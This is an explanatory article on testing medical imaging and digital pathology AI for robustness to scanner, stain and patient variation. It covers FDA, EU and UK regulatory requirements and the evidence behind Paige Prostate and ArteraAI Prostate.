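# Robustness testing of medical imaging and digital pathology AI before clinical use

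## Robustness, image variation and the stages of testing

Medical imaging AI is software that analyses a radiograph, a scan or a digitised microscope slide and returns a finding, such as an outline around a suspected tumour or a probability that a biopsy contains cancer. Developers train most of these systems on images labelled with a diagnosis. The software learns pixel patterns that go with each diagnosis, and those patterns come partly from the disease and partly from the equipment, the laboratory and the patients. Robustness testing means checking, before a system is used in patient care, which changes in equipment, laboratory or patients make it fail.

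*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms for radiology, of which 81% were less accurate on images from outside their development data. Nearly a quarter lost 0.1 or more in AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A small loss is expected because developers tune a system on their own images, but a loss of 0.1 can make the difference between a useful product and a poor one.

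### From biopsy to slide-level result

*Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes what can go wrong as a biopsy is prepared for imaging. In the operating room, electrical cutting can burn the edge of the tissue, and instruments can crush cells. Technicians then fix the sample in a formaldehyde solution, which links proteins together and stops decay; too little fixation distorts the cells. A pathologist examines the specimen by eye, chooses the pieces to process and may mark the margins with ink, which stays visible on the finished slide. Technicians then replace the water in the tissue with paraffin wax and set each piece in a wax block. The piece's orientation in the block determines which plane the image will show, so the image can miss the important structure if the piece is badly turned.

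Next a technician cuts thin sections from the block, usually 2 to 5 micrometres thick. Cutting can fold or tear the tissue, and the thickness of the section also changes the image. Shah, Polónia and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of thickness in *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features*. One technician, using one machine, cut blocks of normal thyroid tissue from 16 patients, each at eight thicknesses from 0.5 to 10 micrometres. All the slides were stained in one batch and scanned on one scanner. Thicker sections were darker and blurrier. Software outlined 94.5 million nuclei in all, and their measured size increased with thickness up to 4 micrometres. Nuclei at 2 and at 5 micrometres differed significantly in average brightness from those at the customary 3, so two laboratories can both follow normal practice and still produce measurably different images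 of nuclei. The experiment used only healthy tissue and did not test a diagnostic system, so it does not show whether these differences affect diagnosis. Some of the change at 5 micrometres and above may also come from the outlining software, which began to merge neighbouring nuclei at those thicknesses.

Tissue sections are almost transparent until they are stained. Haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), the routine stain, colours nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink, but the shades vary. *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging* reports that when Gray and colleagues stained the same tissue repeatedly, the ratio of the two dyes differed by 0.47% on average within a day and by 8.32% between days. It also describes a program by Bautista and colleagues that sorted slide contents into nuclei, cytoplasm, red blood cells and background. The program classified cytoplasm with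 62% accuracy before colour correction and 97% after. Its accuracy for red blood cells rose only from 73% to 77%, so colour variation did not explain all of its errors. *Virtual Evaluation of Hematoxylin & Eosin via Digital Pathology Survey (VEED) Project* lists storage time, temperature, section thickness and individual pathologists' preferences among the causes of stain variation. Laboratories still have no universally accepted objective standard for a good H&E stain.

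The technician then seals the section under a cover slip, which can trap air bubbles. A scanner turns the section into a whole-slide image, which can measure more than 100,000 pixels in each direction. Two scanners with the same nominal magnification of 40× may record different widths of tissue per pixel, such as 0.5 and 0.25 micrometres. Dammak and colleagues point out that a scanner with a weaker lens gives a blurrier picture even when the pixel size is the same. Scanners that photograph the slide in blocks can leave seams where the blocks meet, and a seam may cut a cell in two. Poor focus also removes detail, which later processing cannot restore.

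Most models cannot process such a large image whole, so software discards the empty glass and cuts the tissue into small squares, or tiles. Pale, fatty tissue can be discarded with the glass. A neural network turns each tile into a score or an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the tile, and the software then pools the tiles into one result for the slide. *Machine learning methods for histopathological image analysis* (Komura, Ochi and Ishikawa, 2024) compares ways of pooling. Keeping only the strongest signal can lose context, while averaging dilutes a small tumour among normal tissue. If 20 of a slide's 10,000 tiles contain tumour, averaging gives them only 0.2% of the weight. If only the highest score counts, one tile of folded tissue with a falsely high score can turn the whole slide positive. Many newer systems use attention pooling, in which the network learns how much weight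 to give each tile. This eases both problems, but the weighting is also learned from the training images and may go wrong on an unfamiliar stain.

A pathologist who finds a fold or a bubble on a slide can usually order a new section or cover slip, but an algorithm typically has to work with the file it receives. Dammak and colleagues therefore describe a minor laboratory inconvenience as a "hard failure point" for a model.

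### Radiographs, CT and MRI

Most variation in radiology images comes from the machine and its settings, since no tissue is cut, embedded in wax or stained. In a radiograph, X-rays pass through the body and strike a detector. The detector's design, the exposure and the manufacturer's image processing all affect contrast and sharpness. Patient positioning also varies. Someone too ill to stand has a chest X-ray lying down, which makes the heart look larger. *RadEdit* (2023), a work on stress-testing medical image models, lists resolution, contrast, positioning and the markings on the image among the things that change with scanner and protocol.

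A CT scanner takes X-ray measurements from many angles, and a computer reconstructs cross-sections from them. A lower radiation dose gives a grainier image. The reconstruction setting can favour sharp edges or smooth surfaces, so the same scan can produce visibly different images. Patient size also affects the image, because a larger body absorbs more of the beam.

MRI scanners produce images using a magnet and a programmed sequence of radio pulses. Hospitals commonly use scanners with magnet strengths of 1.5 and 3 tesla, which differ in image noise and detail. Unlike CT, which uses a physical scale with water at zero, ordinary MRI has no fixed scale for brightness, so the same tissue can have quite different pixel values on two machines.

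### Robustness, accuracy and fairness

Researchers use "robustness" loosely. In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 publications and found eight meanings of the term, including resistance to altered inputs, missing data, wrong labels in the training set, a new clinical setting and deliberate attack. A claim that a product "is robust" therefore conveys very little unless its maker specifies what the product is robust to.

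For diagnostic images, the useful meaning of robustness is how well a system keeps its performance when images vary in ways that should not change the diagnosis. A section cut one micrometre thicker from the same tumour should give the same result, but a deeper section that no longer contains tumour should not. Stable results alone are worthless, since a program that labelled every slide benign would also produce them.

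A good average result does not establish robustness, because the test images may hardly vary. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023), a consensus guideline by 117 experts from 50 countries, lists robustness and fairness as separate principles. Fairness concerns how errors are distributed across groups of patients. A system that fails equally for everyone on a new scanner lacks robustness but is not unfair. A system can also perform consistently across scanners and still be unfair, for example if it misses more cancers in women than in men on every scanner. In practice the two problems often occur together, as Balendran and colleagues note for tests on minority groups. If the hospital with the oldest scanner also serves the poorest district, errors caused by that scanner will fall more heavily on poorer patients.

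### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the images used to develop a model and the images it processes in use. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives the example of a model that outlines brain tumours, trained on 3-tesla MRI scans of mostly older patients and then used in clinics with 1.5-tesla machines. The change in image quality is acquisition shift. The clinics' patients also differ in age, which changes the size and look of the brain and the mix of tumours. This is population shift. Disease can also become more or less frequent (prevalence shift) or take a different physical form (manifestation shift).

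How patients are selected for a dataset can cause a shift that no one notices in the images. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) discusses a 2017 competition to predict from a CT scan whether a person would be diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. The people in the dataset were smokers without recent illnesses such as pneumonia. A winning model might do well on held-out scans from the same dataset but mistake another lung disease for cancer in an ordinary hospital.

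Choosing the right correction for a dataset shift requires identifying the kind of shift, not just detecting that something has changed. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), corrections that work for differences in image acquisition fail when the change is in prevalence.

### Counting errors

Testers compare a system's output with a reference standard, the best available answer for each case, such as a consensus of several pathologists. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the system flags. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it does not flag. The invented counts below show one system at three hospitals, with 1,000 slides at each.

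| | Original hospital | Cancer is rarer | New scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer slides: flagged / missed | 180 / 20 | 18 / 2 | 150 / 50 |
| Cancer-free slides: unflagged / flagged | 760 / 40 | 931 / 49 | 760 / 40 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy (all correct results) | 94.0% | 94.9% | 91.0% |
| F1 score | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

Missed cancers rise from 20 to 50 with the new scanner, but accuracy drops by only three points because most slides contain no cancer. By contrast, the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged slides that contain cancer, halves at the hospital where cancer is rarer, although the system detects cancer there just as well. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that accuracy and F1 both depend on prevalence and are among the most frequently used measures in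 the field. Sensitivity and specificity, reported separately, are safer for comparing hospitals, but they can also be affected because disease may be milder where it is rarer, and milder disease is harder to detect.

Both figures depend on a threshold, the score above which the system flags a case. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not use a threshold and is the chance that a random diseased case scores higher than a random disease-free one. Some failures may therefore not show up in the AUC. If a new scanner lowers every score by 0.2, the ranking of cases stays the same and so does the AUC, but with a threshold of 0.5, a cancer that used to score 0.6 now scores 0.4 and is not flagged.

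### Who tests, and for which decision

Larson, Rubin and Langlotz (2021), in *Improving AI Software for Healthcare Diagnostics*, propose testing phases like those of drug development: feasibility on a small test set, capability under controlled conditions, effectiveness in real clinics with a separate check at each site, and durability over time. Testing is less orderly in practice, and no single document governs it. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* found no radiology framework that covers every stage from development to monitoring. Testing still happens at four points, each of which requires a decision.

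In bench testing, the developer's engineers run the model on stored images, alter those images, compare scanners and repeat the tests after each software change. They use the results to decide what to fix and when to freeze the design. Bench results tend to overstate performance, because developers who repeatedly use the same test set gradually fit the model to it. Castro and colleagues describe this leakage as a major problem for regulators.

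The study for the regulator tests the finished version. The manufacturer plans and pays for the study, which usually uses cases from outside hospitals. It is designed around the intended use, the formal statement of what the device does, for which patients, on which images and for which users. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration uses this evidence to decide whether the company may market the product. Larson and colleagues want third parties to carry out more of this evaluation because manufacturers have an interest in a good result.

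A hospital that buys the product must then decide whether to use it with its own stain and scanners. Its pathologists or radiologists and technical staff run an acceptance test on the hospital's own images. The sample is often too small to repeat the manufacturer's study, but that study may have included no images from this laboratory. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* treats the responsibility as shared between vendors and users, following the example of radiation oncology, where clinics routinely use complex machines that can do serious harm. Vendors should disclose how they address robustness, and users should run their own quality checks on the system.

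Monitoring begins once the system is in use and informs the decision to keep, change or withdraw it. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* distinguishes setting drift, which arises when a model moves to a new place, from temporal drift, which develops as patients, equipment and working habits change. An acceptance test can reveal setting drift on the first day, but detecting later changes requires monitoring. Errors are harder to count during monitoring because, as Castro and colleagues observe, images in routine use lack a verified diagnosis.

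## What regulators ask developers to show

Before selling most diagnostic AI, a manufacturer must satisfy a regulator or, in the European Union, an approved inspection body. The rules cover in some detail how to organise a test, but give very little guidance on how many scanners, laboratories or patients it must include. Manufacturers propose those numbers for each product, and reviewers accept or reject them.

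### Three routes to the US market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers three main routes to market. In a 510(k) submission, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. In a De Novo request, the manufacturer of a new type of device asks the FDA to create a category for it. The agency does so if the probable benefits outweigh the risks and rules can keep the device safe and effective. Premarket approval (PMA) is for the highest-risk devices, and the manufacturer must show directly that the device is safe and effective.

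A De Novo decision can shape many later products, so the evidence behind the first product matters for them too. In September 2021 the FDA granted a De Novo request for Paige Prostate, software that points pathologists to suspected cancer in prostate biopsies, and wrote a new regulation for devices of that type. *AI in the Pathology Lab*, the regulatory consultancy Innolitics' comparison of four authorisations, shows that a second prostate cancer detector, Galen Second Read, was authorised under the same regulation in January 2025 by the 510(k) route. The College of American Pathologists' *FDA Down Classifies AI Software Algorithm Devices* describes that route as less burdensome for manufacturers.

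### The FDA's draft guidance of 2025

In January 2025, the FDA set out what it wants from AI devices in general in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The agency's website still listed the document as a draft in July 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on its B-list, the lower-priority of its two lists. Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, said in April 2026 that the centre still planned to issue it, according to MedTech Dive. Even a final version would not be binding, because "should" in FDA guidance means a recommendation, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. A separate FDA discussion paper (2026) covers generative devices.

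Much of the FDA's draft guidance concerns keeping test data away from developers. It asks manufacturers to describe the controls that keep test images separate from development, and says that these images should generally come from different sites from those used in development. New patients from the same hospital are not enough because, as the agency explains, their images may share a confounder with the training data. For example, if every diseased case in the training data came from one instrument, a model can learn to recognise the instrument instead of the disease. If the test images have the same flaw, the model will still score well and the test won't reveal the error.

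The draft says that a single site is generally inadequate for clinical validation and that at least three geographically diverse US clinical sites or health systems "may be appropriate". The FDA also suggests mixing settings, such as a large academic hospital and a community hospital. Hospitals in different states can still use the same scanner and stain, so the number of sites is only a rough guide to variety. The FDA therefore also asks manufacturers to describe the equipment, imaging protocols, disease severity and patient characteristics in the test set, and to explain how these represent the intended patients. Manufacturers who rely on foreign data should compare the patients and medical practice with those in the United States, and the FDA may want a higher share of US data for AI than for other devices.

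Developers may remove incorrect or incomplete records from their training data, but they should process test data only in ways that match real use. A team that discarded blurred slides by hand before testing would be measuring performance on a cleaner set of images than hospitals produce. The FDA also asks how the reference standard was established. If it is based on clinicians' opinions, the manufacturer should report how many clinicians took part, their qualifications, what information they had, and how much they disagreed.

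The agency then asks for results by subgroup, because a good overall result can hide a poor result in one subgroup. The subgroups should generally include sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and imaging equipment, such as the brand of camera. A subgroup has to be large enough for a statistically reliable result only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. For other subgroups, the FDA asks for "reasonable numbers" of patients. A company that makes no claim about a particular scanner can therefore report results for that scanner from fairly few cases.

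All of this belongs in a statistical analysis plan, where the manufacturer states the main outcomes, the thresholds for success with a clinical justification, the reasoning behind the sample size, and how the analysis will account for testing several hypotheses at once. The manufacturer has to write the plan before testing because a study with five sites, four scanners and a dozen patient groups produces many results, and some will look good by chance. The FDA also asks for a record of the software version tested and an explanation of any departure from the protocol, so it can tell whether the manufacturer adjusted the model after seeing the test data.

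The FDA's draft is least demanding on robustness. Manufacturers should assess how well the model performs under "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use", but only as appropriate to the risk. They should measure repeatability and reproducibility "when feasible, and appropriate". If they use synthetic images, the FDA wants them to explain how they generated the images and why the images suit the purpose. A developer could follow the draft closely and still submit no experiment that tests the model on the same tissue stained in two ways.

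For software that helps doctors read images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the software. The FDA accepts that testing before sale may not fully control the risk of later drift, but it generally does not require a 510(k) submission to include a plan for monitoring performance.

### Binding rules for pathology software

Pathology software of the same type as Paige's must also comply with a regulation, 21 CFR 864.3750. The regulation, *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*, sets out special controls, the conditions that every device of this type has to meet.

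The manufacturer must train the software on cases that reflect the conditions likely in use, including different types and lengths of fixation, various slide-processing techniques, several sites and difficult diagnoses. An independent validation set must contain enough slides to demonstrate accuracy and include subsets relevant to the intended use.

A precision study is compulsory too. It must use several input devices, such as scanners, and measure variation between operators, within one scanner, between scanners and between sites, on specimens that include the full range of challenging cases. The manufacturer assesses precision by how well repeated results agree. Finally, the manufacturer must run a reader study with the intended users. It has to include enough cases from each relevant subset, among them subsets defined by scanning characteristics, for the manufacturer to give a performance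 estimate and a confidence interval for each. (A 95% confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result. It narrows as cases are added.)

These controls are stricter than the draft guidance, but the regulation mentions fixation and slide processing only in connection with the training data. The precision study covers scanners, operators and sites, so a manufacturer can meet the precision requirement by rescanning finished glass slides, without cutting or staining any tissue again. The regulation requires performance to be "acceptable, as determined by FDA", but does not specify how many cases are "sufficient", how wide a confidence interval may be, or what level of agreement passes.

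The label must describe situations in which the device may fail, such as poor image quality or use in certain patient groups. It must also summarise results by factors such as patient demographics and scanning equipment, where these apply.

### The evidence for Paige Prostate

The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Paige Prostate*, which Innolitics reproduces, shows what the agency accepted in the case that established this device type. Paige.AI trained the software on 33,543 slide images from one US institution, all scanned on a Leica Aperio AT2. It then validated the software on a different make of scanner, the Philips Ultra Fast Scanner, which is the only one named in the intended use.

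| Study | Slides | Scanning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 311 cancer, 417 benign | One Philips scanner | Sensitivity 94.5%, specificity 94.0% |
| Repeated scans | 35 cancer, 36 benign | Three scans, one scanner and operator | Correct on 99.0% of cancer scans and 94.4% of benign scans |
| Different scanners | The same 71 slides | One scan on each of three scanners, with three operators | Correct on 100% of cancer scans and 93.5% of benign scans |
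| Pathologists with and without the software | 171 cancer, 356 benign; 16 readers | One Philips scanner | Sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8%; specificity from 88.4% to 89.5% |

Paige.AI deliberately made the task hard in the study of the software alone. Nearly half of the cancer slides contained no more than 0.5 millimetres of tumour, and the software also had to mark the right place. Under this rule it missed 17 cancers, classifying nine slides as benign and flagging eight others but marking the wrong place.

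About 44% of the slides came from the institution that had supplied the training slides, though from different patients. The rest came from 217 outside sites around the world, which had fixed, cut and stained their own tissue before sending the slides to that institution. This makes the outside slides the best evidence on robustness in the submission. Sensitivity was nearly the same, at 94.1% on the institution's own slides and 94.9% on the outside slides. Specificity was 96.7% on the institution's own slides (95% confidence interval 93.0% to 98.5%) and 91.9% on the outside slides (87.7% to 94.7%), so the false alarm rate on benign slides was 3.3% for the institution and 8.1% for the outside sites.

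The FDA traced the false alarms to artefacts, including pen marks and blur caused by differences in tissue thickness. It suggested that more varied patients and preparation methods might explain the gap between the two sources. But all the outside slides went through one scanner at the home institution, so they provide little evidence about slides scanned elsewhere.

The precision study used three scanners, but all were within that same institution, at different locations. The AI classified the cancer slides correctly every time. On benign slides it averaged 93.5% correct, but it classified only 30 of the 36 correctly on all three scanners, so one in six produced at least one false alarm. Changing scanners doesn't explain all of this variation, since four of the 36 also produced at least one error when one operator scanned them three times on one machine.

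In the clinical study, 14 general pathologists and two specialists in urological pathology read each slide unaided and then immediately again with the software's result. Average sensitivity rose by 7.3 percentage points (confidence interval 3.9 to 11.4), with individual gains ranging from 0.6 to 24 points. The 1.1-point change in specificity could have been due to chance. The study counted "defer for more information" as a positive answer, and most of the improvement came from these deferrals. On average, each reader changed about 13 cancer slides from "benign" to another answer, and between 10 and 11 of those changed to "defer".

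The FDA expected the benefit per patient to be "substantially lower" than 7.3%, because patients often have 12 to 14 biopsy samples taken at once and pathologists can order extra stains. When it announced the authorisation, the agency also said that the study had not evaluated the effect on patients' final diagnoses. The company left out slides with blur, folds or other artefacts if a pathologist judged that they compromised interpretation. This restriction matters more for robustness, because it means the reader study provides little evidence about the kinds of slides that had caused problems for the software when it worked alone.

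The submission predates the 2025 guidance but looks strong against it on the number of laboratories and weak on the separation of sites. It also provided limited evidence on patient groups. The FDA summary gives the racial make-up of the accuracy study but breaks down the results only by the source of the slides. Only 26 cancer slides came from Black patients. If the software had detected cancer in 24 of them, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would have been about 76% to 98%.

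### A prognostic device for comparison

In July 2025 the FDA authorised ArteraAI Prostate, also through a De Novo request. It analyses the same kind of biopsy slide, but estimates how likely a man with prostate cancer that has not spread is to develop distant metastases, or to die of the disease, within ten years. Innolitics' *ArteraAI Prostate* describes the clinical evidence as a retrospective study of 886 patients. The ten-year risk of metastasis was 28.1% in the group the software classed as high risk, compared with 8.1% overall.

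Artera trained its software using patients' later outcomes as the ground truth, as Innolitics explains, and the data came from several randomised trials and other clinical studies. The FDA records 1,133 cases of metastasis and 931 deaths from prostate cancer in the training data. Outcomes are a firmer standard than a pathologist's opinion. Using them also makes a retrospective design hard to avoid, because a prospective study of ten-year risk takes at least ten years.

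An error caused by the scanner would be harder to catch in Artera's prognostic software than in Paige Prostate. When Paige Prostate marks a spot of folded tissue, the pathologist can look at the spot and dismiss it, but nobody can tell by looking at a slide that a ten-year risk should have been 9% instead of 14%. Agreement between scanners therefore deserves more weight for a prognostic device, especially Artera's, which accepts images from FDA-cleared interoperable scanners, whereas Paige's original authorisation named only one scanner.

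### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the EU, diagnostic AI that reads radiographs or scans comes under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), and diagnostic AI that reads tissue slides comes under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR). For most of these products, a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national government, examines the evidence and issues a certificate. The IVDR is more explicit about robustness. Its Annex I requires manufacturers to demonstrate, where applicable, analytical performance such as repeatability and reproducibility, as well as diagnostic sensitivity and specificity. The MDR requires software to be repeatable and reliable and to perform in line with its intended use. Neither law specifies how many scanners or laboratories the testing must cover.

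The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body, and places further duties on its developers. Under Article 10, training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also account for the geographical and functional setting in which people will use the system. A developer with slides from a single university laboratory would struggle to argue that they represent district hospitals across Europe. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and the instructions for use must declare the accuracy figures. The article also calls for resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. This plausibly covers unfamiliar stains, although the article does not mention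 images.

The EU's device regulations and AI Act apply side by side, and a manufacturer can keep a single set of technical documents for both, according to MDCG 2025-6, guidance that national device authorities and the EU's AI Board issued in June 2025. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices.

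In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the device regulations that would move the MDR and IVDR to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws. Articles 10 and 15 would then no longer apply directly to medical devices, and the Commission would have to write comparable requirements into device law. The European Parliament and the member states must agree before the change takes effect. A developer planning a study now would be unwise to count on it, since the IVDR already requires representative data and reproducible results.

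In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives. These rules let manufacturers of many in vitro diagnostics declare conformity without an outside assessment, and the MHRA has been preparing reforms that would require independent checks for more software. Products with an EU certificate can also enter the British market during a transitional period, while Northern Ireland follows EU device law. For AI testing, the MHRA has so far relied largely on principles. It published ten of them jointly with the FDA and Health Canada in 2021, including that training and test data should be independent and that study participants should represent the intended patients. It has also run a trial scheme, the AI Airlock, in which it works with manufacturers on difficult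 questions about evidence. Neither the regulations, the principles nor the trial scheme sets a minimum number of sites or scanners for testing.

### What audits of cleared devices found

Most products have had less public evidence behind them than Paige Prostate. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined FDA summaries for 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. Manufacturers had tested 126 of them only retrospectively, on data collected before the evaluation. For 93 devices, the public documents did not report evaluation at more than one site.

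A later audit suggests that the problem persisted as the number of products grew. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviewed 903 devices and found a reported clinical performance study for 505. Of those 505 studies, 41 were prospective, and fewer than a third reported results by sex. The two audits counted different things, so their percentages cannot be used to show a trend.

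Both audits could also count only what the FDA and manufacturers had made public. A summary that omits the number of sites may describe a study done at ten hospitals. That possibility helps the manufacturer's case more than it helps a hospital choosing a product, which has only the public documents and whatever the vendor agrees to disclose.

Retrospective testing is a less serious fault than readers might infer from these counts. Paige.AI used stored slides to include 217 outside sites and a large share of tiny tumours, which a prospective study could have collected only slowly. The weakness is that whoever selects the archived images may exclude a folded tissue section that a working laboratory would have scanned anyway. Prospective enrolment limits this freedom to choose, but a prospective study at one hospital with one scanner would provide less evidence about robustness than a well-chosen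 retrospective sample from many hospitals.

### Whether the rules should set numbers

Regulators ask developers for representative data and precise results but, as critics point out, define neither. Paige's precision study shows the practical consequence. On the third scanner, the software classified 32 of 36 benign slides correctly, or 88.9%, with a confidence interval from 74.7% to 95.6%. The true rate of false alarms on that scanner could therefore have been anywhere from about 4% to 25%. Even the higher rate might be tolerable in software that only prompts a second look, but an equally imprecise estimate of missed cancers would not be acceptable in software that decides which slides a pathologist never sees.

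Regulators argue for flexible requirements because products differ. The FDA says it decides what testing to require according to risk, and it encourages companies to discuss their plans with reviewers in advance. Requiring tests on five scanner models would be pointless for a product authorised on only one, and requiring at least 300 cancer cases could keep software for a rare tumour off the market. A company could also easily meet a quota for hospitals without testing differences in staining, by recruiting ten hospitals that all send their slides to the same laboratory to be stained.

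These are good reasons not to set one number for every device, but weaker reasons to leave each device's own number unpublished. A company and its reviewers may agree on a sensible sample, but a hospital that later reads the summary cannot tell whether a wide confidence interval was a deliberate choice or the best the available slides allowed. Regulators could keep their discretion and still require each manufacturer to publish, with its results, the minimum performance it had decided in advance to accept on any scanner or at any laboratory, and the precision it had planned for measuring that performance. Paige.AI would then have had to say before the study whether a lower limit of 75% on one scanner was good enough.

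## Deciding what to test and what counts as a pass

A manufacturer that sets its own minimum performance first has to decide which images the minimum applies to. The decision starts from the intended use, since every phrase in it affects which images are included. In *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology*, Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022) use the term "target population of images" for all the images a system may encounter within its intended use. A test set is a sample from that population. Their committee of commercial developers, pathologists and researchers advises defining the population before anyone collects a slide.

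### From intended use to target population

The intended-use statement for Paige Prostate, reproduced in Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, limits the software to needle biopsies, so it doesn't cover whole prostates removed in surgery. The tissue must be formalin-fixed and paraffin-embedded, which excludes the frozen sections that surgeons request during an operation. The slides must be H&E-stained and scanned on one model of Philips scanner.

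The target population includes everything the statement does not exclude, and the statement does not mention earlier treatment, the laboratory or section thickness. The population therefore includes slides from men who had hormone treatment or radiation, which can change how prostate tissue looks. The accuracy study had 16 such slides among its 728, and only two of the 16 contained cancer.

Suppose a company is developing a cancer detector for prostate biopsies. Its intended use covers H&E-stained needle biopsies from adult men, scanned at 40× on scanner models A, B or C. The software analyses each slide before the pathologist opens it and outlines any suspicious areas. The pathologist still reads every slide but may look less carefully at slides without outlines.

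The company's statement of intended use specifies the tissue, the stain and the scanners, but not how bad an image can be before it falls outside that use. Homeyer and colleagues added increasing amounts of simulated dirt and blur to an image of a prostate section. The resulting images range from clearly usable to clearly unusable, with no obvious cutoff. They recommend giving the people who sort the slides example images from both sides of the cutoff.

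Which slides the main test includes should also depend on what happens in the hospital. If a technician checks every scan and repeats the blurred ones, badly blurred slides will rarely reach the software, and the company can leave them out. If nobody checks the scans, the test should include those slides. For the invented detector, two pathologists exclude a slide only if both would ask for a new scan or a new section. They decide without seeing the software's result, and disputed slides stay in, so that the company cannot remove the software's failures by calling them unsuitable.

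Homeyer and colleagues concede that even a careful definition describes the target population only roughly, so nobody can prove that a test set represents it. The population also changes over time, even if the intended use stays the same.

### Listing what can vary

The next step is to list how images within the intended use can differ. Homeyer and colleagues sort these differences by origin, and the pathology column below condenses their list. They say much of their advice also applies to radiology but give no radiology list, so the right-hand column is a parallel list based on how radiographs and scans are made.

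| Origin | Pathology slides | Radiographs, CT and MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Age, ethnicity, disease stage, rare forms of disease, other illnesses | The same, plus body size, implants and earlier surgery |
| Sampling | Amount of tissue, share that is diseased, burnt or torn tissue, surgical ink | Body region covered, view, patient's position, cropped anatomy |
| Preparation | Fixation, section thickness, folds, strength of stain, air bubbles, pen marks, age of slide | Contrast agent and its timing, breath-holding, movement |
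| Imaging | Scanner model, focus, resolution, lighting, seams between image blocks, compression | Manufacturer, dose or magnet strength, scan settings, reconstruction, resolution |
| Annotation | Disagreement between pathologists, ambiguous cases | Disagreement between radiologists, findings without a confirmed diagnosis |

For each entry, the company has to decide whether the correct answer should stay the same. A pen mark should never change it. Less tumour on the slide makes the task harder, but the answer is still "cancer" until the tumour is gone.

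Unlike the other origins, annotation alters the reference standard, not the image. In Paige Prostate's accuracy study, 11 of the 311 "cancer" slides showed atypical small acinar proliferation, a group of glands that look suspicious but aren't abnormal enough for a firm diagnosis. Counting these slides as benign would have changed the measured sensitivity and specificity even though the software was the same.

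Nobody can test every combination of variations. Homeyer and colleagues list 26 kinds of variation, not counting those in annotation. If each had only two settings, such as thick or thin, or sharp or blurred, there would be about 67 million combinations.

### Ranking the risks

Manufacturers usually use ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, to help choose among these variations. The standard defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity (ISO 2025, draft guidance on machine learning). Under the standard, manufacturers decide how much risk is acceptable.

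Under ISO 14971, a greater chance that someone will notice an error lowers the probability of harm, because a wrong result that a pathologist corrects in time does no harm. The standard's definition of risk does not include that chance as a separate part. Failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method, commonly scores ease of detection separately, along with the severity and frequency of each possible fault. ICON's *Managing risk for medical devices* (2025) calls it a misconception that a manufacturer must use this method to estimate risk.

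The company can estimate that probability from how often the condition occurs, how many extra errors the software makes when it does, and how many of those errors the pathologist misses. The figures below are invented. The first four rows refer to slides with cancer and the last to cancer-free slides.

| Risk | Slides affected | Extra errors on those slides | Share of errors not caught | Uncaught errors per 10,000 slides | Severity |
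|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner C lowers the scores | 30% | 5% | 30% | 45 | Serious: missed cancer |
| Hormone treatment has changed the tissue | 3% | 20% | 50% | 30 | Serious: missed cancer |
| The stain is pale | 10% | 8% | 30% | 24 | Serious: missed cancer |
| Part of the slide is blurred | 5% | 16% | 10% | 8 | Serious: missed cancer |
| Pen marks cause false alarms | 4% | 20% | 10% | 8 | Minor: needless extra stain |

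Treated tissue ranks second because pathologists also find it hard to read. It would rank last if only the software's errors counted, with 60 per 10,000 slides compared with 80 each for pale stain, blur and pen marks. A pathologist can see that a slide is blurred and compensate, but gets no such warning when treatment has shrunk the cancer cells and made them look harmless. Blur and pen marks tie at eight uncaught errors, but blur ranks higher because it causes missed cancers, which are worse than the unnecessary stains caused by pen marks.

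These estimates are uncertain because the company makes them before the main test, using bench results, complaints about similar products and the experience of laboratory staff. If hormone treatment affected 2% of slides instead of 3%, pale stain would move into second place. The table is good enough for deciding where to focus testing, but it cannot show that the product is safe.

Public documents contain little information about how manufacturers decide what to test. According to the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces, Paige.AI's hazard analysis covered the cause, probability and severity of each hazard, the measure used to control it, and the check that the measure worked. The FDA judged the analysis sufficient. The summary does not list the hazards, so other developers cannot tell whether pale stain was among them.

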